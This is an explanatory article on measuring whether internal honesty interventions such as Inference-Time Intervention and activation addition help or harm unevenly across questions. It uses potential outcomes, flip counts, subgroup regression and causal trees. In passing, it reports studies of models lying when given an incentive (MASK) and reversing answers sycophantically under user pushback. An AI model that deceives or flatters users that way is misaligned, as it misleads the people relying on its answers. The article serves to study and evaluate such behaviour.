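# Does an Internal Honesty Intervention Work Equally Across Prompts, Domains and Question Types?

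## What is an internal honesty intervention?

An internal honesty intervention changes a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into an answer, to make its answers more truthful or honest. It leaves the model's weights and the user's prompt unchanged. The best-known method, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), was introduced in 2023 and doubled a small chatbot's score on a standard test of truthfulness. Researchers usually report the average score over a whole test with and without the intervention. That average can rise even when many individual answers stay the same or get worse.

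### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector to compute an update, then adds that update to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model uses its final value to compute probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An activation is the vector at a particular layer and token.

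Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, small units that run side by side and bring in information from other tokens. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, write a layer with H heads, leaving out its other components, as

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h \, \mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the stream entering layer $l$. The matrix $P$ projects it into the head's smaller space, Att mixes in information from other tokens, and $Q$ maps the result back into the stream.

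A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a property of the text. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, and in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell applied probing to language models to predict whether statements were true (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*). A linear probe multiplies the activation by a learned weight vector θ and converts the result into a probability. This creates a flat boundary with most true examples on one side and most false ones on the other. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) defines the truth direction as the vector perpendicular to that boundary. Other papers use the term for any direction along which true and false examples separate, and this looser sense is the useful one here.

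There is decent evidence that such directions exist. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) combined visualisations, probes and causal experiments, and concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. It is less certain what a given probe detects. Bajwa and Poesio cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which truth probes failed even on negated sentences, which suggests that those probes had learned features that merely correlated with truth in the training data.

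### Truthfulness and honesty

The word "honesty" in the name of these methods covers two properties. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define them by what has to follow when a system states some sentence S:

- **Truthful:** if the system states S, then S is true.
- **Honest:** if the system states S, then the system believes S.

A model that learned the wrong date for a battle and repeats it is honest but untruthful, while one that learned the right date and gives another to please the user is neither honest nor truthful. Evans and colleagues also call a system "undeluded" if it believes only true things, so a system that is both honest and undeluded is automatically truthful. *Representation Engineering* (2023) uses the distinction between honesty and truthfulness to sort false answers into capability failures, where the model faithfully reports a mistaken belief,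 and dishonesty. A test that only checks answers against the facts cannot distinguish between the two.

Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a public standard partly because it is unclear whether language models have beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition, in which a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. The benchmark then asks about the same fact in a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie, and counts a lie when the model's statement contradicts its belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

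ITI involves both truth and honesty. Its training labels mark answers as factually right or wrong, but its rationale is closer to honesty, because Li and colleagues targeted mistakes where the model in some sense "knows" the right answer and fails to give it. Their evidence was a gap of about 40 percentage points between how often a probe on LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, could tell true answers from false ones and how often the model itself produced a true answer. The comparison favors the probe, since random guessing would get half of the true-or-false judgements right but would not produce true sentences. Still, the gap is large enough to make it plausible that the model had information about some of the right answers it failed to give.

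A vector computed in advance from other questions can help when the model has already learned the right answer or when declining to answer counts as a success, but it cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

### TruthfulQA

Declining to answer does count, at least in part, on the benchmark that ITI used, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance, conspiracies and superstitions. The questions target "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. For 437 of the questions, Lin, Hilton and Evans tested drafts on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it reliably got right. They used what they learned to write the other 380, which they did not filter. The benchmark therefore targets the weaknesses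 of one model from 2020 and is not a representative sample of what users ask.

At the time, the best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, though Ren and colleagues note that even larger models have since reversed that trend.

TruthfulQA has a multiple-choice track and a generation track. On the multiple-choice track, the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to prewritten true and false answers. Li and colleagues count a question as correct when a true answer gets the highest probability. On the generation track, the model writes a sentence, and a human or a fine-tuned GPT-3 model grades it for truth and informativeness.

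The grading needs both a truth score and an informative score because Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that only ever said "I have no comment" would be perfectly truthful, so the informative score marks down answers that give little information. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a model that replies "You smash a mirror" scores 1.0 for truth and 0.0 for information. "I have no comment" scores 1.0 and 0.1. The main metric in the ITI paper is the product of the two scores, true × informative.

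### Inference-Time Intervention, step by step

The method needs access to a model's activations and a few hundred labelled answers. Li and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. They pair each TruthfulQA question with each of its reference answers and label every pair true or false, which gives 5,918 pairs.
2. They run the pairs through the model, record what every attention head outputs at the last token, and train one probe per head on four fifths of the data they set aside for this. The remaining fifth shows how well each probe does. Many heads in LLaMA-7B were no better than chance. The best one, in layer 14, reached 83.3%.
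3. They rank the heads by that accuracy and keep the top K. They leave all the others alone.
4. For each head they keep, they average its activations over the true pairs and over the false pairs. The vector from the false mean to the true mean, scaled to length one, is the direction θ. They also measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ.
5. While the model writes its answer, they add α·σ·θ to the output of each chosen head, and repeat this at every generated token. The multiplier α is the strength.

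In the formula for a layer given earlier, write $z_l^h$ for the Att term, the output of head $h$ before $Q$ maps it back into the stream. ITI changes only that term:

$$z_l^h \;\leftarrow\; z_l^h + \alpha \, \sigma_l^h \, \theta_l^h$$

Here θ is zero for every head outside the top K. There is no theory for choosing K and α, so Li and colleagues tried a range of values and settled on K = 48 heads and a strength of α = 15 for LLaMA-7B. As α increases, the combined score rises and then falls, because a weak push has little effect and a strong one makes the model less useful.

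Step 4 contains a choice that looks odd at first. Having trained all those probes, Li and colleagues use them only to pick the heads, and take the direction from the two means instead. They had compared the options on LLaMA-7B, tuning the strength separately for each:

| Direction of the push | True × informative (%) |
| --- | --- |
| No intervention | 30.5 |
| Random | 31.2 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 |
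| False mean to true mean | 42.3 |

Steering with the direction that best detects truth had little more effect than steering with a random one, probably because a probe tilts its boundary to avoid directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. This helps the probe classify examples but may make its direction worse for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this on three newer models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moving gradually from a probe-like direction to the mean difference. In all three models, the best direction for steering truthfulness was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detecting it. This pattern may not be general, though. Bajwa and Poesio found it for deception in Llama-3.1-8B but found the opposite for sycophancy, which is changing an answer to agree with what the user says or seems to want.

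### The same push for every question

Nothing in the added term depends on the question. The directions, the standard deviations and the strength are all fixed before the user types anything, so everything ITI does to a layer collapses into one constant vector:

$$\alpha \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h \, \sigma_l^h \, \theta_l^h$$

According to Li and colleagues, this vector can be written permanently into the model's bias terms, the constants that its layers already add, with almost no extra computation. The model then adds the same vector at every token of the answer, whether the question is about mirrors or tax law. *Representation Engineering* lists this failure to adapt to the input as a drawback of fixed vectors, and proposes computing a new vector for each input from a pair of contrasting prompts.

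An identical push does not produce an identical effect. Suppose $m(x)$ is the margin by which the model favours a true answer over a false one when its activations are $x$. Adding a small constant vector $c$ changes the margin by roughly

$$\nabla m(x) \cdot c$$

and although $c$ is the same everywhere, the gradient $\nabla m(x)$ depends on where the question has put the activations. For some questions it may be close to zero. For others it may point the wrong way, and then the push makes the false answer more likely. Even if the margin grew by the same amount on every question, the answer would change only where the model had been slightly on the wrong side to begin with. A firmly held misconception would survive, and a question the model already got right would have nothing to gain.

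Li and colleagues acknowledge that shifting activations along any direction will also distort other information encoded there. They hoped that small shifts to a few dozen heads would leave fluency and knowledge mostly intact. The extent to which they do could also differ from question to question.

### A simpler variant

Much of the later work skips the search for heads. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, add one vector to the residual stream at one layer. They start from two-option questions and make two copies of each, identical except for the last letter: one ends in the answer that shows the behaviour of interest and the other in the answer that does not. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations $a_L$ of the two copies at layer $L$, taken at the position of that letter:

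$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n) \in D} \left[ a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n) \right]$$

Here $p$ is the question, $c_p$ and $c_n$ are the two answers, and $D$ is the set of all such triples. Because the copies share everything else, most of what is peculiar to a question cancels out. An earlier method, which *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes, took its vector from a single pair of prompts; averaging over hundreds of pairs makes it less noisy. At run time the intervention is one line, here in the notation of *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026):

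$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Panickssery and colleagues apply it at every token after the user's prompt. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour.

They built vectors for seven behaviours, two of which bear on honesty. On 50 held-out questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the answer that showed hallucination, meaning made-up content, an average probability of 0.54. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered this to 0.42, and adding it raised it to 0.78. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, as intended, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60. Like ITI, contrastive activation addition pushes every input in the same direction, so the argument about margins applies to both. Later work has applied honesty vectors to larger models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended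 Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

### The headline result

ITI became famous for raising the true × informative score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues found the directions on one half of the questions and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves, so they never tested a direction on the questions used to find it. However, all the questions came from the same benchmark. Alpaca is a small model from 2023, and the result is now mostly of historical interest, but it set the pattern for how people report these methods.

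Some of the changes behind such figures are welcome. Li and colleagues give an example in which the unmodified model's answer is that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, while the modified model's answer is that the pieces will break.

The average does not show how many answers improved and how many got worse. Scored on truth alone, Alpaca rose from 32.7% to 66.6% with ITI, a gain of about 34 questions in every hundred. ITI could have corrected 34 false answers and spoiled none, or corrected 50 and spoiled 16. There is also some evidence that steering in general may work on some inputs and fail on others in partly predictable ways. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) trained a classifier on the model's internal states during the first few tokens of an answer, which predicted with moderate success whether steering would take effect. Does an average like Alpaca's describe most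 of the questions, or only some of them?

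## What does it mean for the effect to be unequal?

We need to define the effect on a single question before we can ask whether an average describes most of the questions. Statisticians do this with potential outcomes. *From Controlled to Undisciplined Data* (Dominici, Bargagli-Stoffi and Mealli, 2020) traces the idea to Ronald Fisher's and Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised experiments, which Donald Rubin later extended to non-experimental data. Each question $i$ has two potential outcomes, the score of the model's answer without the intervention, $Y_i(0)$, and the score with it, $Y_i(1)$. On a right-or-wrong test, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.

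The definition only works for one fixed intervention. ITI at strength 5 and ITI at strength 15 are two different treatments with two sets of effects. The definition also assumes that the outcome for one question does not depend on what happens to the others. A long chat breaks this assumption unless the researcher treats the whole chat as one unit, because earlier answers stay in the prompt.

### Individual, average and subgroup effects

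The individual effect is the difference between the two outcomes:

$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

It is +1 if the intervention repairs a wrong answer and −1 if it spoils a right one. It is 0 if the answer is right both times or wrong both times. The average effect over $N$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\right] = \bar{Y}(1)-\bar{Y}(0)$$

The right-hand side is the usual comparison of two test scores. The left-hand side is the share of questions repaired minus the share spoiled.

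The share spoiled is the fraction harmed. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls it the "fraction negatively affected" and defines it as

$$P\big(Y(0)=1,\; Y(1)=0\big)$$

Kallus argues that nobody should call a change harmless just because its average effect is zero.

In one sense the effect is almost always unequal. No single question can gain 0.1 of a right answer, so an average of +10 points has to come from some questions changing and others staying put. It is more useful to ask whether the differences follow features that someone could check before asking the question, such as its subject or its wording. This is what the subgroup effect measures. Wang, Ayer and Yang (2025), in *Causal Clustering for Conditional Average Treatment Effects Estimation and Subgroup Discovery*, give the standard formula for it, under the name conditional average treatment effect (CATE):

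$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x\right]$$

$X$ stands for the features of the question, the prompt or the model. A feature is a moderator if $\tau(x)$ varies with it. A subgroup effect is an average, so a group can improve overall while results on some of its questions get worse.

### Seeing both outcomes

A doctor never sees both outcomes for one patient, who either takes the drug or does not. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Randomised trials can estimate the average effect by comparing a treated group with an untreated one, but they do not show what fraction of patients were harmed. In an example from Kallus, half of a website's users click on something under the old design and half click under the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over half of the users and driven away the other half, and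 more data of the same kind could not distinguish these two cases.

Such data only set limits. If all a researcher has is the two averages, the fraction harmed lies between

$$\max\{0,\ \bar{Y}(0)-\bar{Y}(1)\} \quad\text{and}\quad \min\{\bar{Y}(0),\ 1-\bar{Y}(1)\}$$

Alpaca's truth score rose from 32.7% to 66.6% with ITI. The share of questions on which ITI turned a true answer into a false one could be anywhere from 0% to 32.7%, so the published scores are compatible with ITI having spoiled none of Alpaca's true answers or all of them.

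With a language model, a researcher can measure the fraction of answers harmed instead of settling for limits on it, by running the same prompts with and without the intervention and comparing the answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, contrasts this with medicine, where nobody can undo a treatment to get another independent sample. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token, one run with the intervention and one without show its effect on every question, so the researcher can count how many were harmed. Reporting only the two averages leaves out this fraction, which takes almost no extra work to calculate.

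Greedy decoding is not always deterministic in practice, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. That order can change with the hardware and with the batch size, the number of prompts the hardware processes together. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on twelve set-ups. In a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, it did not vary at all. The two models that did not write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points even in the 16-bit format.

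These changes start where the top two candidate tokens have almost the same score. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared single prompts with batches of 32 on a small Qwen model. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 token choices, all of them at such near-ties. Running the same prompts alone a second time changed none. Rare token changes still add up over a long text. On a set of school mathematics problems, more than half of the answers differed somewhere in their text between the two batch sizes, though many of those differences would not affect whether the final answer was correct. A larger batch also does not always have a larger effect. In a demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt produced different text in a batch of 8 but not in batches of 32 or 128.

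It is therefore sensible to use the same hardware, batch size and number format in both runs, with 32-bit numbers where possible. One can also measure the remaining variation, as *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) does by rerunning an unchanged model with other batch sizes and row orders and counting the answers that change.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions under greedy decoding, with and without an honesty intervention, and gets this flip table:

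| | Right with it | Wrong with it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right without it | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong without it | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, so the average effect is +10 points. But the intervention also turns correct answers into wrong ones on 5% of all questions, or one in ten of those the model used to get right.

Flips first became a metric in work on compressed models, which store their weights with less precision to save memory. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reported that compression often changed accuracy by 2 points or less while flipping 5% of answers or more. In one of the comparisons that Singh (2026) made in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.58 points of each other. Behind that gap, 9.12% of the questions went from right to wrong between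 the versions and 8.54% went the other way. (Measured flips under honesty interventions come later.)

Now suppose the 1,000 questions fall into two groups:

| Group | Questions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Effect (points) | Harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 800 | 130 | 20 | +13.75 | 2.5% |
| B | 200 | 20 | 30 | −5 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 50 | +10 | 5% |

The overall effect is the sum of the group effects, each weighted by the group's share $w_g$ of the questions:

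$$\sum_g w_g\,\tau_g = 0.8 \times 13.75 + 0.2 \times (-5) = 10$$

The weights belong to the test. If 80% of what users ask comes from group B, the same intervention on the same model has an average effect of

$$0.2 \times 13.75 + 0.8 \times (-5) = -1.25$$

and the fraction harmed rises from 5% to 12.5%. The average turns negative once group B makes up more than about 73% of the questions. All this assumes that users' group B questions resemble the ones in the test, which is not guaranteed either. TruthfulQA's mix of questions, for one, is unlikely to match anyone's actual use.

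*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) shows how much an average effect can depend on the mix of questions. The treatment was a line of pushback from the user, with no change to activations, and the outcome was whether the model reversed its verdict on a moral question. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 reversed itself 25.5 percentage points more often on average than in a control without that line. The effect was 91.7 points on the ten questions where the model's answers had been most evenly split beforehand, and 17.5 points on those it had answered the same way in all 21 trial runs. The same model would have scored much worse on a test with more borderline questions.

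### When the model samples its answers

Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give the example of an evaluator who unknowingly compares two identical copies of a model in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. The evaluator will find questions that one copy gets right and the other gets wrong.

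The size of the problem is easy to work out. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, two independent runs go from right to wrong with probability

$$p(1-p)$$

and from wrong to right equally often. At $p = 0.5$ that is 25% in each direction, with no intervention at all. Two hundred such questions among the 1,000 would produce about 50 flips from right to wrong by chance, which is as many as the whole example contains. The average effect survives, because chance flips in the two directions cancel out apart from some noise. The fraction harmed does not.

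The solution is to define the individual effect as a change in probability:

$$\tau_i = p_i(1) - p_i(0)$$

$p_i(0)$ and $p_i(1)$ are the chances of a correct answer without and with the intervention, and the intervention harms a question when $\tau_i$ is negative. To estimate the two chances, the researcher samples many answers to each question under both conditions. When both chances are near 50%, it takes 200 samples per condition to reduce the standard error of $\tau_i$ to 5 percentage points, or 400,000 answers for a 1,000-question test. Estimating a group average takes far fewer because the noise from individual questions partly cancels.

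More samples do not remove all the uncertainty. Wang splits the variance of a score $A$ on a question $x$, with the random draw written as $\epsilon$, into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

Some of the variation in results comes from differences between questions, and some comes from resampling the answer to the same question. Averaging over repeated samples reduces only the second kind. It still helps a lot, because the second kind was typically larger when Wang compared pairs of models question by question.

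An easier check is to run the unmodified model twice with different random seeds and count the answers that flip. If 48 answers go from right to wrong between the two baseline runs, then 50 such flips under the intervention are no evidence of harm. Huang and Zhang use a similar control. They replay the same conversation without the pushback and subtract how often the model changes its answer anyway.

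But subtracting the baseline flips does not give the fraction of questions harmed. Suppose the intervention raises one question's chance of a right answer from 50% to 70%. Its right-to-wrong flips fall from 25% to 15%, because the second answer is wrong less often. Questions like this lower the total flip count relative to the baseline, which can hide real losses on other questions. The baseline comparison is good at catching false alarms, but measuring harm still takes repeated samples.

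Using the same random numbers in both conditions also reduces noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that this changes how answers are paired without changing either condition's average, and in their experiments it needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. If the intervention raises the chance of the right answer from 50% to 62% on a question with two one-token answers, then with independent draws 31% of paired runs flip to right and 19% flip to wrong. With shared draws and a suitable sampler, 12% flip to right and none flip to wrong. Longer answers benefit less because the two texts diverge after the first token that differs. Harmful flips can fall from 19% to zero without any change in either condition's behaviour, which is a good reason to define harm by probabilities when answers are sampled.

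### The choice of scale

Whether two groups respond equally also depends on the units. The log-odds of a right answer are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and adding 0.5 to them multiplies the odds by about 1.65. Here is what that same shift does to three questions:

| Chance of a right answer before | After | Gain in points | Cut in wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 8% | +3 | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | +12 | 24% |
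| 95% | 97% | +2 | 38% |

Which question appears to benefit most depends on how the effect is measured. In log-odds, the effect is the same in every row. In percentage points, the middle question gains most, but the easy question has the largest proportion of its wrong answers removed. Hardt and Recht (2021) note in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that fields differ by convention in whether they report odds or risks.

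A constant shift in log-odds is a reasonable first model of steering. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards personas such as narcissism. At moderate strengths, the log-odds of an answer matching the persona changed in proportion to steering strength, so the probability followed an S-shaped curve that flattened near 0% and 100%. At large strengths, this pattern broke down. The paper's full model, which also included the number of examples in the prompt, predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. However, the paper fitted averages over many prompts, so the close fit does not show that every prompt gets the same shift, and none of the personas was about honesty.

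The flattening can still create differences between groups even when the intervention shifts their log-odds equally. If a model starts at 50% on medical questions and 95% on geography, a uniform shift of 0.5 in log-odds adds about 12 points in medicine and 2 in geography. That gap matters to someone counting mistakes, but it is little evidence that the truth direction works differently in geography. Comparing log-odds is a better way to test that.

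### Differences in size and differences in sign

The direction of an effect is the same on all of these scales. If the chance of a right answer falls, the odds fall too, and the proportion of wrong answers rises. So a uniform positive shift can explain why one group gains less than another, but not why a group loses.

If every group gains, but by different amounts, a new mix of questions can shrink the average gain but can't turn it into a loss, and no group is worse off with the intervention on. If one group loses, whether the average effect is positive or negative depends on who is asking, as in the example, and there is a case for switching the intervention off for that group.

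A claim about an effect's direction therefore needs stronger evidence than a claim about its size, and small groups often can't provide it. Group B lost 5 points because the intervention spoiled 30 answers and repaired 20. A fair coin tossed 50 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

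## Which statistical methods find the groups that gain or lose?

Running the same questions with and without the intervention gives a measured effect, $D_i$, for each question. Finding the groups that gain or lose means finding features that predict $D_i$. A researcher can name the groups in advance or let an algorithm search for them. Searching takes much more data, and most tests of honesty interventions are too small to support much more than a short table of groups named in advance.

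### A table of subgroups

The simplest method is to pick a few groups before the experiment and report the mean of $D$ in each, with a confidence interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with question-by-question differences whenever two models answer the same questions. The standard error of the mean change over $n$ questions is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(D)/n}$$

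and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. In the earlier worked example with 1,000 questions, the average effect comes out at +10 ± 2.7 points. Ignoring the pairing, as if the two runs had used different questions, would widen that to ±4.3.

Here are the two groups from the same example:

| Group | Questions | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 800 | +13.75 | +10.9 to +16.6 |
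| B | 200 | −5 | −11.9 to +1.9 |
| A minus B | | +18.75 | +11.3 to +26.2 |

The data leave little doubt that group A gains more than group B, but they do not settle whether group B loses anything.

Only the last row tests whether the effect is unequal, and it is easy to leave out. A clear effect in one group and no clear effect in another don't show that the groups respond differently, though people often conclude that they do. A small group can have the same effect as everyone else but an interval too wide to show it.

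### How many questions it takes

Suppose 40% of answers flip and the mean effect is 13 points, so the intervention repairs 26.5% of answers and spoils 13.5%. Since $D^2$ is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = 0.40 - 0.13^2 \approx 0.383$$

which makes the standard deviation about 62 points. With 20 questions, the 95% interval is ±27 points. With all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, it is ±4. But the average TruthfulQA category has only about 21 questions. A category that truly matched the average could easily come out anywhere from −14 to +40.

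Comparing two groups is harder still, because both estimates are noisy. Adapting Miller's sample-size formula to two separate groups, the number of questions needed in each is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2 \cdot 2\,\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\delta^2} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.383}{0.10^2} \approx 600$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap to detect, 10 points. The two $z$ values correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. The total is 1,200 questions, four times the roughly 300 needed to detect a 10-point average effect. Splitting TruthfulQA into two equal halves would reliably reveal only gaps of about 12 points or more.

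When the model samples its answers, drawing several per question makes smaller differences detectable. In a hypothetical comparison of two models on 198 questions, Miller calculates that increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Regression with interaction terms

Features overlap. Legal questions may also be longer and contain more negations, so a table by subject could be picking up an effect of length. Cross-classifying by all three soon leaves a handful of questions in each cell. A regression can estimate the features together. Each question contributes one row per run, with $T = 0$ for the unmodified model and $T = 1$ for the modified one:

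$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X + \beta_3 (T \times X) + \varepsilon$$

If $X$ is 1 for group B and 0 for group A, then $\beta_1$ is the effect in group A (+13.75 points) and the interaction coefficient $\beta_3$ is how much the effect differs in group B (−18.75 points). The coefficient $\beta_2$ is only how much better or worse the unmodified model does on group B than on group A. With more features, the researcher adds an interaction for each, and each coefficient then compares questions that are alike on the other features.

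This regression measures effects in percentage points. A logistic regression has the same terms but measures them in log-odds, so the two can give different results. In the earlier example of a uniform shift in log-odds across medicine and geography, the first regression would give a 10-point interaction and the second would give none. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) uses the logistic form to test whether markers of uncertainty change how often a model corrects itself, though the researchers inserted text instead of changing activations.

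Rows from the same question are not independent, so standard errors have to be clustered by question. Questions about a shared passage have to be clustered by passage for the same reason. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34, compared with 0.44 from the formula that assumes independence. Paraphrases also need clustering, because ten wordings of one question provide much less independent information than ten different questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions and keeps their paraphrases together.

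Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, fitted an interaction model to actual pushes along truth directions. For a statement such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", they pushed the activation just before the last word towards truth or away from it. They then recorded how the log-probability of the correct word changed, and did the same for a random word. Their interaction coefficient is the extra effect on the correct word:

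$$\beta_3 = (\Delta^{+}_{\text{correct}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{correct}}) - (\Delta^{+}_{\text{random}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{random}})$$

The plus and minus signs mark the direction of the push. The analysis, which clustered by statement, is a good test of whether a push targets the right answer instead of disturbing every word alike. It does not show which statements respond best, because the model contains no features of the statements, though these would be easy to add.

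### Partial pooling

Small groups produce the most extreme estimates, even when the true effect is the same everywhere. Someone who ranks 38 categories by measured effect will probably find small ones at both ends. Partial pooling corrects for this by pulling each group's estimate towards the overall mean, and it pulls noisier estimates harder:

$$\tilde{\tau}_g = w_g\,\hat{\tau}_g + (1-w_g)\,\bar{\tau}, \qquad w_g = \frac{\nu^2}{\nu^2 + s_g^2}$$

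Here $\hat{\tau}_g$ is the group's measured effect, $\bar{\tau}$ is the overall mean, $s_g$ is the group's standard error and $\nu$ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups.

Suppose $\nu$ is 8 points and the overall mean is +13. A category of 20 questions with a measured effect of −15 gets a weight of 0.25, and its pooled estimate is +6. A category of 200 questions with the same measured effect gets a weight of 0.77, and its pooled estimate stays negative at −8.5.

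The pooled estimate is the best guess if nothing else distinguishes the small category from the rest, but reporting it alone could hide a real harm in that category. So it makes sense to publish the raw estimate next to it, and to write more questions for any category where the two have opposite signs.

The spread $\nu$ has to be estimated from the data, roughly by taking the variance of the measured effects and subtracting what sampling error alone would produce. If nothing is left, every group's estimate is the overall mean. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a standard estimator of this kind, due to DerSimonian and Laird, to combine results from 48 pairings of a model with a dataset. For their own probe's direction at the larger of two strengths, the pooled standardised effect was 0.44. The variance they report implies a standard deviation of about 0.28 between pairings, which is large relative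 to the mean. However, they pooled absolute values, so a pairing in which the push moved the correct word the wrong way would have counted as a positive effect.

### Causal trees and forests

All of this assumes that the researcher has thought of the right features, and sometimes nobody has. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager, 2024) describes several studies that found no average effect of hospitalising suicidal patients on their later suicidal behaviour. A 2023 study then found that hospitalisation helped one group of patients and harmed another.

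A causal tree is an algorithm that searches for such groups. With paired runs, building one goes like this:

1. Record features of every question, such as its subject, its length and whether it contains a negation.
2. For each feature and each possible cut-off, divide the questions in two and compute the mean of $D$ on both sides.
3. Score each division, and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Repeat inside each of the two groups, and stop before the groups become too small.

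Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, give the usual score for a division into groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ questions:

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{(n_1+n_2)^2}\,(\hat{\tau}_1-\hat{\tau}_2)^2$$

The second factor rewards a large gap between the two effects. The first is largest for an even split and penalises lopsided ones. Here is one step on the 1,000 questions from the worked example, with two invented rivals to the split between A and B:

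| Candidate split | Questions | Effects (points) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group B / group A | 200 / 800 | −5 / +13.75 | 56 |
| Short / long questions | 500 / 500 | +13 / +7 | 9 |
| One rare topic / all others | 20 / 980 | −20 / +10.6 | 18 |

The rare topic has the biggest gap, over 30 points, but it covers so few questions that the split between A and B scores much higher. The algorithm would choose that split, then look for further splits within the 800 questions and within the 200.

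A single tree can change completely when a few questions change. A causal forest grows many trees, each on a random subsample of the data, and averages their predictions. With paired runs, the researcher can skip the adjustments needed for medical data and train an ordinary random forest to predict $D_i$.

Many causal forests use one part of the data to choose the splits and another part to measure the effects within the resulting groups. This is called "honest" estimation, but the term is unrelated to honesty in models. Using the same data for both steps would exaggerate the differences in effect between groups, because the algorithm picks splits where those differences look large, and some look large by chance.

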